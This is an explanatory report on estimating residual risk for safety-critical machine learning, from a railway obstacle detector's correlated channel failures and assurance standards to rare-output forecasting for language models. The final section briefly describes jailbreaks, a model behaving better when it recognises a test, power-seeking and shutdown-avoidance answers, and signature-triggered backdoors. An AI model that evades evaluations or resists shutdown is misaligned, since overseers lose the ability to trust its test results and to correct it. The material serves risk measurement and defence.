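2. For each image and channel, use an existing explanation method to find the pixels that were essential to the answer.
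3. Apply a chi-squared test, which compares how often combinations of results occur with how often they would occur if the two channels were independent.
4. If the test indicates dependence, retrain the network or change its structure.

The test examines which pixels the channels' answers depend on, but the hazard calculation requires their misses to be independent. Two channels that work well should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so the test may detect dependence in a good pair. Conversely, one channel might rely on outlines and the other on texture, and both could still miss a log under snow.

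Testers could apply the chi-squared test to the misses themselves, but it would not be sensitive enough. If all 450,000 images in Peleska and colleagues' simulated test campaign showed obstacles, two independent channels would both miss about 720 of them, give or take 27. A shared portion of 0.00003 would add about half an image. The smallest shared portion the test could reliably detect is about 0.005, more than 150 times larger. Detecting 0.00003 would take around ten billion images.

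Counting the obstacles that all six channels miss would take much less testing. If the channels were independent, this would almost never happen in a few million images, so even one such case would suggest a common cause. Finding no such cases in the 2.5 million representative images that the rule of three requires would support the limit without assuming independence. The same result on the 450,000 images would support a hazard rate of 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, less than six times the limit. Each test would need matching images from all the cameras, including in bad weather.

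### Why separately built channels fail together

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written by different people fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a missile-defence program from the same specification, without communicating. Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million random inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the average failure rate was 0.0007 per input, and that joint failures were frequent enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

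In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using different models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the failing programs made the same mistake of calculating the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

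Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group. If the programs had failed independently, the average for a group would have been below one. An assessor who multiplied the individual failure rates would therefore have underestimated a group's failure rate by a factor of hundreds.

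Programs can fail together even if their developers share no ideas or code, because some inputs are harder than others. According to the survey *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014), Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a statistical model of this in 1985. Write θ(x) for the difficulty of input x, meaning the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. The average of θ over all inputs is the failure probability of one program. For two programs developed separately by the same method,

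P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, joint failures are more common than independence would predict.

Suppose, for example, that one obstacle in ten appears in poor light. Each of the six channels misses 31% of these obstacles and 1% of the others, which gives an average of 4%. In any given light, the channels are completely independent. The chance that all six miss is

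0.1 × 0.31⁶ + 0.9 × 0.01⁶ ≈ 8.9 × 10⁻⁵.

This gives a hazard rate of 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, more than 20,000 times the published figure and 74 times the limit.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs developed by different methods, for which different inputs may be difficult. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) applies their model to image networks. Their model replaces the variance in the formula with a covariance, which can be negative. If a camera channel is less reliable in poor light and a radar channel is less reliable with wooden objects, they may fail together less often than independent channels would. This is a good reason to combine different technologies, but all six channels in the freight calculation use camera images. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar or lidar, which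 measures distances with laser light.

### Shared errors between trained networks

Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, tested pairs of networks on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Two similar networks had error rates of 0.42% and 0.49%. They gave the same wrong answer on 0.21% of the images, about a hundred times the 0.002% on which both would be wrong if their errors were independent. When Doran and Reif paired the first network with one of a different type, the two still gave the same wrong answer on 0.19% of the images, nearly half of the first network's errors. The networks had the same training images, which may explain part of the overlap.

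*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) uses a driving simulator to study a task closer to obstacle detection. It counts missed objects, wrong labels and false alarms, and measures how many of these errors all the versions in use shared. It compares a setup in which different networks use one camera with a setup in which one network uses several cameras, mounted up to 60 cm from the centre.

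| Number of versions | Errors common to all: different networks | Errors common to all: different cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 11.4% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 9.7% |

If all five networks were wrong as often as the first and failed independently, they would share about 0.03% of errors, not 4.4%. Two closely related networks had 15.6% of errors in common, while the best pair, which had different designs, had 7.1%. Nagao and Machida point out that no voting rule can correct an error that every version makes.

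Language models also tend to make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. If obstacle detectors behave the same way, better training could lower each channel's miss rate while raising the share of misses the channels have in common.

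Shared errors are also hard to detect in operation, because the channels agree. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) examined probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to predict whether a claim is true. When the more accurate of two probes was wrong, the other disagreed with it only about 40% of the time.

None of these experiments used railway images or a conventional second channel, so they do not provide a value of s for the freight detector. But the overlaps they found are thousands of times larger than the 0.00003 the detector could tolerate. A developer claiming such a small overlap would need strong evidence from the detector itself.

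### What the railway standard allows

Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that EN 50129 accepts redundancy as a protection only against random hardware faults. Two relays in separate cabinets have no particular reason to wear out on the same day, but two networks trained without images of snow may well both fail when it snows. The researchers therefore conclude that the railway standards alone are not enough to certify the detector, and turn to newer standards for autonomous vehicles.

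The calculation by Peleska and colleagues relies on a rule from EN 50129. They argue that the design does not have to detect triple faults, because each module fails less than 2 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. Nearly all of that rate comes from the network and the image-processing software overlooking obstacles, and these are systematic failures. The margin is also small. The paper mentions 0.05 as an example of a network's error rate, and if both channels missed obstacles at that rate, a module would fail 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour.

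### Taking credit for a checker

A developer can also add a simple checker that examines the network's answer. The hazard rate then becomes

K × P(network misses) × P(checker misses, given that the network missed).

With one network that misses 4% of obstacles, the last factor must be at most 0.00003, measured on obstacles that the network missed.

The checker also has to look for the dangerous kind of error. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024), Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues simulated a train that uses a network to recognise signals in a shunting yard. A checker based on conventional image processing rejected any detected signal that lacked the expected features. A separate safety shield stopped the train if the network detected no signal where a map showed one. The table shows the results of 500 simulations for each combination.

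| Safeguards | Runs without a dangerous situation | Distance travelled (model units) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6 |
| Checker | 63.2% | 221 |
| Safety shield | 82.8% | 248 |
| Both | 63.0% | 217 |

Without safeguards, the train was safe only because falsely detected stop signals halted it almost immediately. The checker removed every false detection but also rejected many correct ones, so adding it to the shield made the train less safe. In some runs, the network correctly recognised a signal that allowed the train to proceed, so the shield let it continue. The signal then changed to stop, the checker rejected the new detection, and the train ran past the signal.

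A checker that can only reject reported obstacles would likewise make the freight detector more dangerous. To reduce the hazard, the checker has to be able to reject reports of a clear track, for example when laser measurements don't show both rails unbroken as far as the train's stopping distance.

Showing by testing alone that such a checker is good enough would take as much work as testing the whole detector. By the rule of three, a limit of 0.00003 requires 100,000 obstacles that the network missed and the checker caught. At a miss rate of 4%, collecting them would take 2.5 million obstacle images. But engineers may be able to support a simple checker with other evidence, such as a proof or a complete review of its code.

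Littlewood and John Rushby examined systems of this kind in 2012. If a checker has no relevant faults at all, the system cannot fail dangerously when the network does. A failure therefore requires both that the checker is faulty and that the network misses. Whether the checker has a fault is already settled before the next obstacle appears, so an assessor who knows both probabilities can multiply them:

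P(system fails) ≤ P(network misses) × P(checker has a relevant fault).

The same reasoning applies if the six-channel detector replaces the network. Suppose the detector passes 450,000 random tests without a joint miss, which supports a rate of 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If there is a 90% chance that the checker has no relevant fault, the combined rate is 5.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is within the limit. This calculation requires the assessor's doubts about the two parts to be unrelated. If nobody considered branches hanging above the track, both the test images and the checker's specification may omit them. The checker's random hardware failures need a separate allowance.

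### Taking credit for a fallback

A fallback, such as a remote driver or an emergency stop, acts only when something triggers it. The share of misses it prevents is

P(trigger, given a miss) × P(fallback works in time, given the trigger and the miss).

If a warning accompanies 99% of a network's misses and a remote driver stops the train in time after 95% of those warnings, the fallback stops the train in time for about 94% of all misses. A single network with a miss rate of 4% would then have a hazard rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, still 2,000 times the limit. The 95% figure has to allow for the delay in the radio link and the train's braking distance.

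A disagreement between channels cannot trigger the fallback when all six report a clear track. The developer can take credit for the fallback in that case only if something else can trigger it, such as a trackside sensor or a remote driver who watches the line continuously. Fences reduce the number of obstacles that reach the track. If they cut the number of demands from two a day to one every ten days, the hazard rate falls by a factor of 20, provided the remaining obstacles are no harder to detect.

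## How the estimate enters the safety case

The developer needs more than an estimated hazard rate to show that a train may run. The safety case must also include the limit the rate must meet, the confidence behind the estimate, the assumptions it depends on, and the name of whoever accepts the remaining risk.

### From an estimate to a decision

An acceptance criterion is the rule for deciding whether the remaining risk is low enough. For the freight detector, it is at most one false all-clear per ten million hours. Figures like this come from broader principles. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually cited as TR 5469, deals with AI in safety functions. Its text, which BIS has also issued as an Indian standard, mentions four such principles:

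- **ALARP** (as low as reasonably practicable): the developer reduces the risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth.
- **GAMAB** (from the French for "overall at least as good"): the new system must be at least as safe as a comparable existing one.
- **MEM** (minimum endogenous mortality): the system may add only a small fraction to the natural death rate of the age group with the lowest one.
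- **PRB** (positive risk balance): the system must cause less harm overall than the people it replaces.

The choice of principle affects what the developer has to show about undiscovered faults. A comparison with existing trains or human drivers requires the total failure rate, including failures caused by those faults. Under ALARP, the developer has to show that searching further, for example by labelling another million images, would cost far more than the reduction in risk is worth. This requires an estimate of how much risk the search might remove.

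Suppose the freight detector passed 450,000 random test demands without a false all-clear. The developer could claim, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ false all-clears per hour, which does not meet the limit. The claim assumes that the test images match the obstacles on the line, that the test program recognised every miss, and that the train meets about two obstacles a day. The developer should justify each assumption and explain how the railway would notice if it stopped being true. A daily count of obstacles would soon reveal an error in the assumed number, but a mismatch between the test images and the real obstacles could go unnoticed for years.

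Under EU railway law, the company that introduces a significant change signs a declaration that it has controlled all identified hazards and their associated risks to an acceptable level. An independent assessment body reviews the work first. The company cannot list undiscovered faults in the declaration, but the false all-clear is an identified hazard, and the limit on its rate applies whatever the cause, including undiscovered faults.

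### An argument for a traffic-sign detector

Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) in 2021. It divides the work on a learned component into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has an argument pattern, a template of claims that the developer completes with evidence. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, note that AMLAS treats safety as meaningful only within the wider system and its operating conditions.

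Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through similar stages for a network that recognises traffic signs from a car's camera. Engineers first decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. From that, they work out how often the network may miss a single sign, and then how many camera frames it has to get right. The network must therefore detect stop signs, in the correct place, in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. Two further requirements limit false detections and set a maximum position error of 1.2 metres.

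The developer then translates these requirements into a measure that suits the network. Average precision, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how well a detector avoids false alarms as it finds more of the signs. A detection counts as correct only if the predicted box overlaps the true one sufficiently. The network must score at least 0.90 throughout stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign.

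A shortened version of the argument has four claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Where the analysis is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements on the network are strict enough for the car | Analysis of braking distance, frame rate and the number of stop signs | Misses may cluster on the same signs |
| The data represent the roads where the car will drive | About 52,000 images from German roads, without the signs that Britain does not use | British roads, and combinations of conditions with few or no real images |
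| The network meets its requirements | A test set that people outside the development team assembled | Inputs unlike those in the test set |
| The network stays accurate in fog | A score of at least 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 | Thicker haze, and differences between real and artificial fog |

The first claim has a gap because the requirement counts frames. A car at 30 mph covers 80 metres in about six seconds, so at ten frames a second it records about 60 frames of the sign. Suppose one network misses a random 5% of the frames of every sign, while another detects 19 out of 20 signs in every frame and never detects the twentieth. Both detect signs in 95% of frames. Over 100 stop signs, the first network would detect each one many times, but the second would miss five completely. The developer therefore has to count missed signs as well as missed frames.

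An average precision of 0.90 is also not enough on its own to show that the detector meets the 95% requirement. A detector that never raises a false alarm but finds only 90% of the signs would score 0.90, so on the same images it would pass the test for the network and fail the requirement. However, Hawkins requires the developer to justify the claim that the chosen score satisfies all three of the car's requirements.

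Even the wording of a requirement can be ambiguous. The requirement on false detections is that, where there is no stop sign, the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that at least 99% of such frames must have no false detections. At ten frames a second, that would still allow one false detection every ten seconds on average. It could also mean that the network may report a false sign as long as its confidence is no higher than 99%.

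The data have to include every realistic combination of the listed conditions. Four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of daylight, obstruction and damage, make 1,728 combinations. The 52,000 images cover 43 classes of sign, an average of about 1,200 images per class, which is fewer than one per combination if every combination can occur. Hawkins fills gaps with artificial images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. The images of artificial rain support a claim about real rain only if the network reacts to both in the same way.

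The test set contains extra images of extreme and difficult conditions, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, so the share of images the network gets wrong does not estimate its failure probability in use.

To use the fog result, the developer must also convert the haze level of 0.5 into the distance a driver can see. If fog on the car's routes can be thicker than this, the developer can exclude the thicker fog from the permitted conditions. The software that prepares the images could also reject those that are too dark or noisy and put the car into a safe state. Both measures replace part of the claim about the network with a claim about recognising bad conditions, which needs its own evidence.

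### What the standards and the law require

None of the main documents sets a maximum failure rate for a trained network. ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in road vehicles, sets numerical targets only for random hardware failures. At its strictest level, these must cause fewer than one safety goal violation per 100 million hours. For software, the standard prescribes development methods but no target failure rate. The numerical targets therefore do not cover a missed stop sign caused by the network's training.

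ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur even when no part is faulty, for example because a camera or a network reaches the limits of what it can do. It divides driving scenarios into four groups by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. Undiscovered failure classes belong to the unknown hazardous scenarios. The developer has to search for these scenarios to make the group small, and then make each discovered scenario safe. Burton and Herd explain that the standard also requires acceptance criteria, which may be numerical, such as an accident rate. The developer has to choose and justify the figure.

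ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), extends both standards to AI. According to its introduction, AI applications are too varied and the technology changes too quickly for detailed requirements on achieving an acceptably low residual risk. Each project therefore needs its own assurance argument to support the claim that there is no unreasonable risk. One clause covers the roles of numerical targets and qualitative arguments in it. ISO already lists the document as due for revision.

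UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is also built around the safety case. It lists the topics the case must cover and requires the developer to monitor safety indicators in service, but it does not set an acceptable level of risk.

Outside the car industry, TR 5469 gives non-binding guidance. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing safety standards, while Class II needs additional methods. Nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods for Class III. The library that does a network's arithmetic can be Class I, but the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III. According to the BIS edition, statistical evaluation gives a confidence interval for the error rate on a given distribution of inputs, not a hard upper bound. The interval is valid only if the test data are similar enough to the data in service.

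TS 22440, a successor that will set requirements, is in preparation because, according to BSI, existing general standards do not fully cover AI in safety-critical systems. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

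Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of systems classed as high-risk to take measures ensuring that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". It gives no figure for acceptable risk. It also requires analysis of known and reasonably foreseeable risks. A particular undiscovered fault may not be reasonably foreseeable, but a developer can foresee that a trained network will have undiscovered faults.

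These rules do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate.

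The law presumes that a developer who follows a harmonised European standard meets the corresponding requirements. By October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management. Article 9 does not apply directly to trains and road vehicles, but the Commission has to take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules under the laws for those vehicles.

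### Whether the argument needs a number

Since the standards leave the choice open, engineers disagree about whether a safety case should give a failure probability for the network at all.

Gleirscher and colleagues, the Bremen group that did the freight calculation, need an estimate of the network's failure probability because the railway's limit is numerical and the network is one possible cause of the hazard. Leaving the network out of the calculation would amount to setting that probability to zero. Researchers who use conservative Bayesian inference argue that anyone who approves a system must believe that it fails rarely enough, and should therefore state that belief and show how much of the conclusion comes from it and how much from the tests.

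Civil aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system less than about once in a billion flight hours, but DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, assigns no failure rate to software. Instead, its strictest level sets 71 objectives for planning, requirements, code and testing, and someone other than the developer has to check the work for 30 of them.

The argument for this approach is that testing cannot demonstrate such a low rate, as Butler and Finelli showed, and a figure that nobody can check may reassure people without good reason. Software developed this way also has a very good record in airliners. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software met its specification, but the specification was at fault.

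That record is weak evidence about trained networks, because the aviation objectives depend on tracing requirements to code and on structural coverage, and neither is much use for a network. The objection to testing is also weaker for the freight detector than for an aircraft, because 2.5 million representative tests without a failure could support the detector's limit.

Burton and Herd want both kinds of argument. They call a learned system acceptably safe if its probability of meeting its requirements, over the inputs it will receive, satisfies the acceptance criterion. A developer must estimate this probability from a sample of inputs. Burton and Herd call the possible difference between the estimated and actual failure rates the assurance gap.

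They sort the reasons for the gap using a scale by the economist Sheila Dow. The first two levels concern randomness and statistical precision, which a developer can express as a variance or a confidence interval. The third concerns whether the evidence is complete and relevant, and the fourth whether anyone understands the situation well enough to choose the right evidence. A million more test images would narrow a confidence interval, but would not help if the developer had overlooked a kind of pedestrian when deciding what to photograph.

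For a pedestrian detector, Burton and Herd therefore suggest changing the task to detecting every obstacle, human or not, so that the developer no longer has to define a pedestrian completely. They also recommend restricting the conditions in which the car operates. They are more doubtful about monitors meant to recognise unfamiliar images, because such images are hard to define and too rare to provide much evidence. Their scale helps an assessor see which doubts more testing can reduce, but it does not convert the other doubts into a failure rate.

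Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, concentrates on those other doubts. A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. Developers and assessors search for defeaters and must resolve each one or record it as a residual doubt that someone has examined and accepted. The case is ready when no known remaining doubt could reasonably change the decision.

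For the freight detector, one defeater might be that the test images include no snow. The developer could collect images with snow and test the detector on them, or keep the trains off the line when it snows. Otherwise, the developer could record the doubt, estimate how often snow falls and what a miss would cause, and ask the railway to accept the risk. Listing doubts separately also makes a serious omission easier to notice when the average score is high.

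The method can deal individually only with doubts that somebody has thought of. An assessor can still write down the general defeater that the network may fail on some kind of obstacle nobody has imagined. No test can refute this completely, so it has to stay in the case as a residual doubt. Nobody can sensibly accept that doubt without a statistical estimate of how often such obstacles occur.

Some researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence in a whole safety argument from numbers that assessors assign to its parts. In a 2017 paper, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 such proposals, most of which included an example with a plausible result as support. They altered these examples and found that every method could produce implausible results. They concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone uses them to decide whether a critical system should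 enter service.

A simple average of confidence across hazards can hide a failed argument. Suppose an assessor has separate arguments about ten hazards, each with a confidence of 0.99. If one argument fails and its confidence drops to zero, the average is still 0.89, although the system may now be plainly unsafe.

This criticism applies to the prior confidence in conservative Bayesian inference if that figure comes only from an assessor's impression of the development process, but not to a failure rate that testers have measured on a random sample. Such impression-based figures are still useful for comparing how much different doubts affect the estimate. An assessor who cannot say whether the confidence in an assumption is 99% or 99.9% can calculate whether the difference matters, and often it affects the estimate more than anything else does.

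### When an assumption may be false

Suppose a developer shows that a network's failure probability per demand is at most one in a million, provided that a certain assumption is true. The assessor is 99% confident in the assumption and knows nothing about how the network would behave if it were false. Let c be the confidence in the assumption, b the limit if it is true and u the limit if it is false. Then

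P(failure on the next demand) ≤ c × b + (1 − c) × u.

With no information about the second case, u has to be 1, because the network might always fail. The limit is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.01, which is ten thousand times the original figure.

| Limit if the assumption is true | Confidence in the assumption | Limit if it is false | Overall limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 99% | 1 | 0.01 |
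| One in a billion | 99% | 1 | 0.01 |
| One in a million | 99.99% | 1 | 0.0001 |
| One in a million | 99.9999% | 1 | 0.000002 |
| One in a million | 99% | 0.001 | 0.000011 |
| One in a million | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.000002 |

Making the original limit a thousand times stricter has practically no effect. The developer has to become far more certain of the assumption, or find evidence about what happens if it is false.

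The network probably fails much less often than once in a hundred demands, and the developer can correctly say there is a 99% chance that its failure probability is at most one in a million. A hazard calculation has to use 0.01, however, because it must include the remaining 1% chance. The safety case should make clear which of the two figures it gives.

The freight calculation has an assumption of this kind. If the six channels fail independently, the hazard rate is 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If they always miss the same obstacles, it is 0.04 × 2/24, or about 0.0033 per hour. An assessor who is 99% confident in independence, and has no better limit for the other case, gets

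0.99 × 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 0.01 × 0.0033 ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour,

about 330 times the permitted rate. To meet the limit, the assessor would have to be more than 99.997% confident that the channels are independent. Even 99% would be hard to defend, given how many errors different networks have in common.

Most estimates depend on several assumptions. If there are five, each with 99% confidence, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 5%. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding the doubts, here 1% each, because the sum is an upper limit on the total doubt even if the doubts are related. Multiplying the five confidences gives 95.1%, or a doubt of 4.9%, which is nearly the same here, but this requires the doubts to be independent.

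Supposing that the network always fails when an assumption is false is often too pessimistic, because such failures would soon be noticed. Suppose there is a 0.01 probability that the test images don't resemble the obstacles on the line, as the safety case assumes they do, and the detector then handles 1,000 real obstacles without a failure. In the worst remaining case, the failure probability is about one in 1,000 if the assumption is false. A detector with that failure probability still has a 37% chance of handling all 1,000 obstacles correctly, so the doubt adds about 0.01 × 0.37 × 0.001, or 3.7 in a million, to the overall limit. That limit falls from 0.01 to about 4.7 in a million.

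The thousand obstacles have to be a fair sample of those the train will meet later, and a driver has to be ready to brake while the railway collects them. At two obstacles a day, one train would need 500 days to collect them. Fifty trains could do it in ten days, but the sample might then include no obstacles seen in snow.

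## Residual risk in safety cases for general-purpose AI models

Several assumptions that an assessor could make about an obstacle detector, which has one job, do not hold for a large language model. Such a model generates text piece by piece after training on vast amounts of writing, and it can draft a contract, debug a program or explain a blood test. When developers run it as an agent, it also takes actions, such as editing files or sending emails.

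### Assumptions that fail

A safety case covers a stated use in a stated environment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot fully state either, because other companies adapt the model and build it into products in many sectors. An assessor who divides the possible inputs into cells can't show that the list of cells is complete, or say how much real use falls in the missing ones. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu et al., 2026) adds that developers discover a model's abilities after training it, and some only after release. The list of hazards may therefore be out of date soon after the developer signs the safety case.

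The operational profile is also unstable. Users keep finding new applications, and a company that relies on another developer's model may not control when that model changes. If one in a thousand queries next month is of a kind absent from testing, the failure probability could be 0.001 higher than the test estimate.

A person who wants forbidden instructions can reword a request until the model complies, then publish the prompt that worked, known as a jailbreak. The earlier calculations assumed that how often an input occurs is unrelated to whether the network fails on it. That is plausible for a fallen tree, but jailbreaks violate the assumption because they become common as a result of causing failures.

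A model may also recognise a test and behave better in it than in service, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in Anthropic's evaluation. The test results then do not indicate how the model will behave with real users. Running more tests of the same kind cannot rule this out, because a model that behaves well only in tests would pass them all.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Even with a stable profile and honest users, testing could miss a dangerous behaviour that would occur many times a day in deployment. Suppose a model shows the behaviour on one query in ten million. A test with a million random queries has about a 90% chance of missing it. Deployed language models process billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025). At one billion queries a day, the behaviour would occur about 100 times daily.

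If a model answers a million test queries without a failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of three failures per million queries, or 3,000 a day at a billion queries a day. Showing with the same confidence that the model fails at most once a day would take three billion test queries without a failure.

Jones and colleagues extract more information from each query. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same query, repeated 10,000 times, may therefore produce 9,999 refusals and one set of dangerous instructions. The chance that a query produces a given behaviour is its elicitation probability. A tester can calculate this chance for a particular sentence without waiting for the sentence to appear, by multiplying the probabilities the model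 assigns to its successive tokens.

The forecast then works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in a random sample of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Write S(ψ) for the share of queries that score above ψ, and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
4. Extend the line to the point where S is 1/n. This gives the likely score of the riskiest query among n.

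The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of these values approaches one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for which ln S is nearly a straight line at high scores.

In a hypothetical example, the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. On the fitted line, the exponent halves with each tenfold increase in queries, so the riskiest query in 10,000 should produce the behaviour once in 100 attempts, and the riskiest in 100,000 once in 10.

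The same line yields the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. It also helps to estimate the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one dangerous output when the model answers each of n queries once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The probability that at least one query elicits a dangerous output can be high even if each query is very unlikely to do so. With 100,000 independent queries that each have an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁵, it is 63%.

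Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance, then compared forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries with what happened in much larger sets. The table shows the average errors, converted from a logarithmic scale into factors, for this method and for a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

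| Quantity forecast | Typical error, Gumbel method | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Aggregate risk (from 1,000 queries) | factor of 20 | factor of 320 |

For the riskiest query, 72% of the Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If the typical error, a factor of 50, was measured on the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Most of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. The Gumbel forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

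In a more realistic experiment, the testers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The forecasts of whether any query would succeed in more than half of attempts were correct 75% of the time. Another experiment used multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying oneself to another computer. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, which are the questions on which no test prompt had made the misaligned answer the more likely one.

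The method can fail if the sample contains no trace of the relevant failures. Suppose a phrase always triggers a dangerous answer and occurs in one query in 100,000. A sample of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of containing the phrase, and the scores of the other queries may not reveal its effect. The line also depends on just ten points, so another sample might give a noticeably different forecast.

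Forecasts for a deployed model may also have to extrapolate much further than those tested. The experiments extrapolated over at most about three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in service takes six. Jones and colleagues consider this only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but in one of their own experiments the forecasts tended to be too high, and the error grew as they extrapolated further. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and real queries come from the same distribution, which would not hold if an attacker adapted to the model.

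### Estimating rare outputs from the model's structure

A tester who can see inside the model has other options. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied three small language models with one, two and four layers. They defined eight distributions of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code, and had each model output its highest-scoring token. The task was to estimate how often the model would output a particular token.

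Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution to measure the true token probabilities. They chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, so most of these tokens would probably not appear in a random sample of that size. The rarest appeared only about four times in the 4.3 billion runs, so even their measured probabilities are rather uncertain.

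One approach, importance sampling, makes the rare event more common in testing and then corrects the estimate to account for this. Suppose the target token appears exactly when the input begins with a certain word, which happens once in a million inputs. The tester puts that word first in half of the test inputs and counts each appearance of the token as 0.000002, the word's real frequency divided by its frequency in the test. The token appears in half of the runs, so the average over all runs is 0.000001, the token's real frequency.

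The tester must first find which words to favour. Wu and Hilton calculated how the target token's score responds to each word at each position. One version of their method treats the positions separately. The other changes one word at a time in a random walk that favours high-scoring inputs, so it can find combinations of words. Treating positions separately worked better for the smaller models, and the random walk worked better for the larger ones, in which combinations probably matter more.

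Importance sampling fails if the search never finds an input that produces the event, because the estimate is then zero. A backdoor triggered only by a valid digital signature would cause this failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. Finding an input with a given hash is practically impossible, but the probability that a random input has that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hash as a random number.

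Their other approach, activation extrapolation, does not need to find such an input. The most successful version works on the internal numbers from which the model calculates its final scores:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record these numbers each time.
2. Split each record into two parts: a, which lies along a direction that favours the target token, and b, which contains everything else.
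3. Combine every a with every b, which gives n² artificial records.
4. Count the share of artificial records in which the target token has the highest score.

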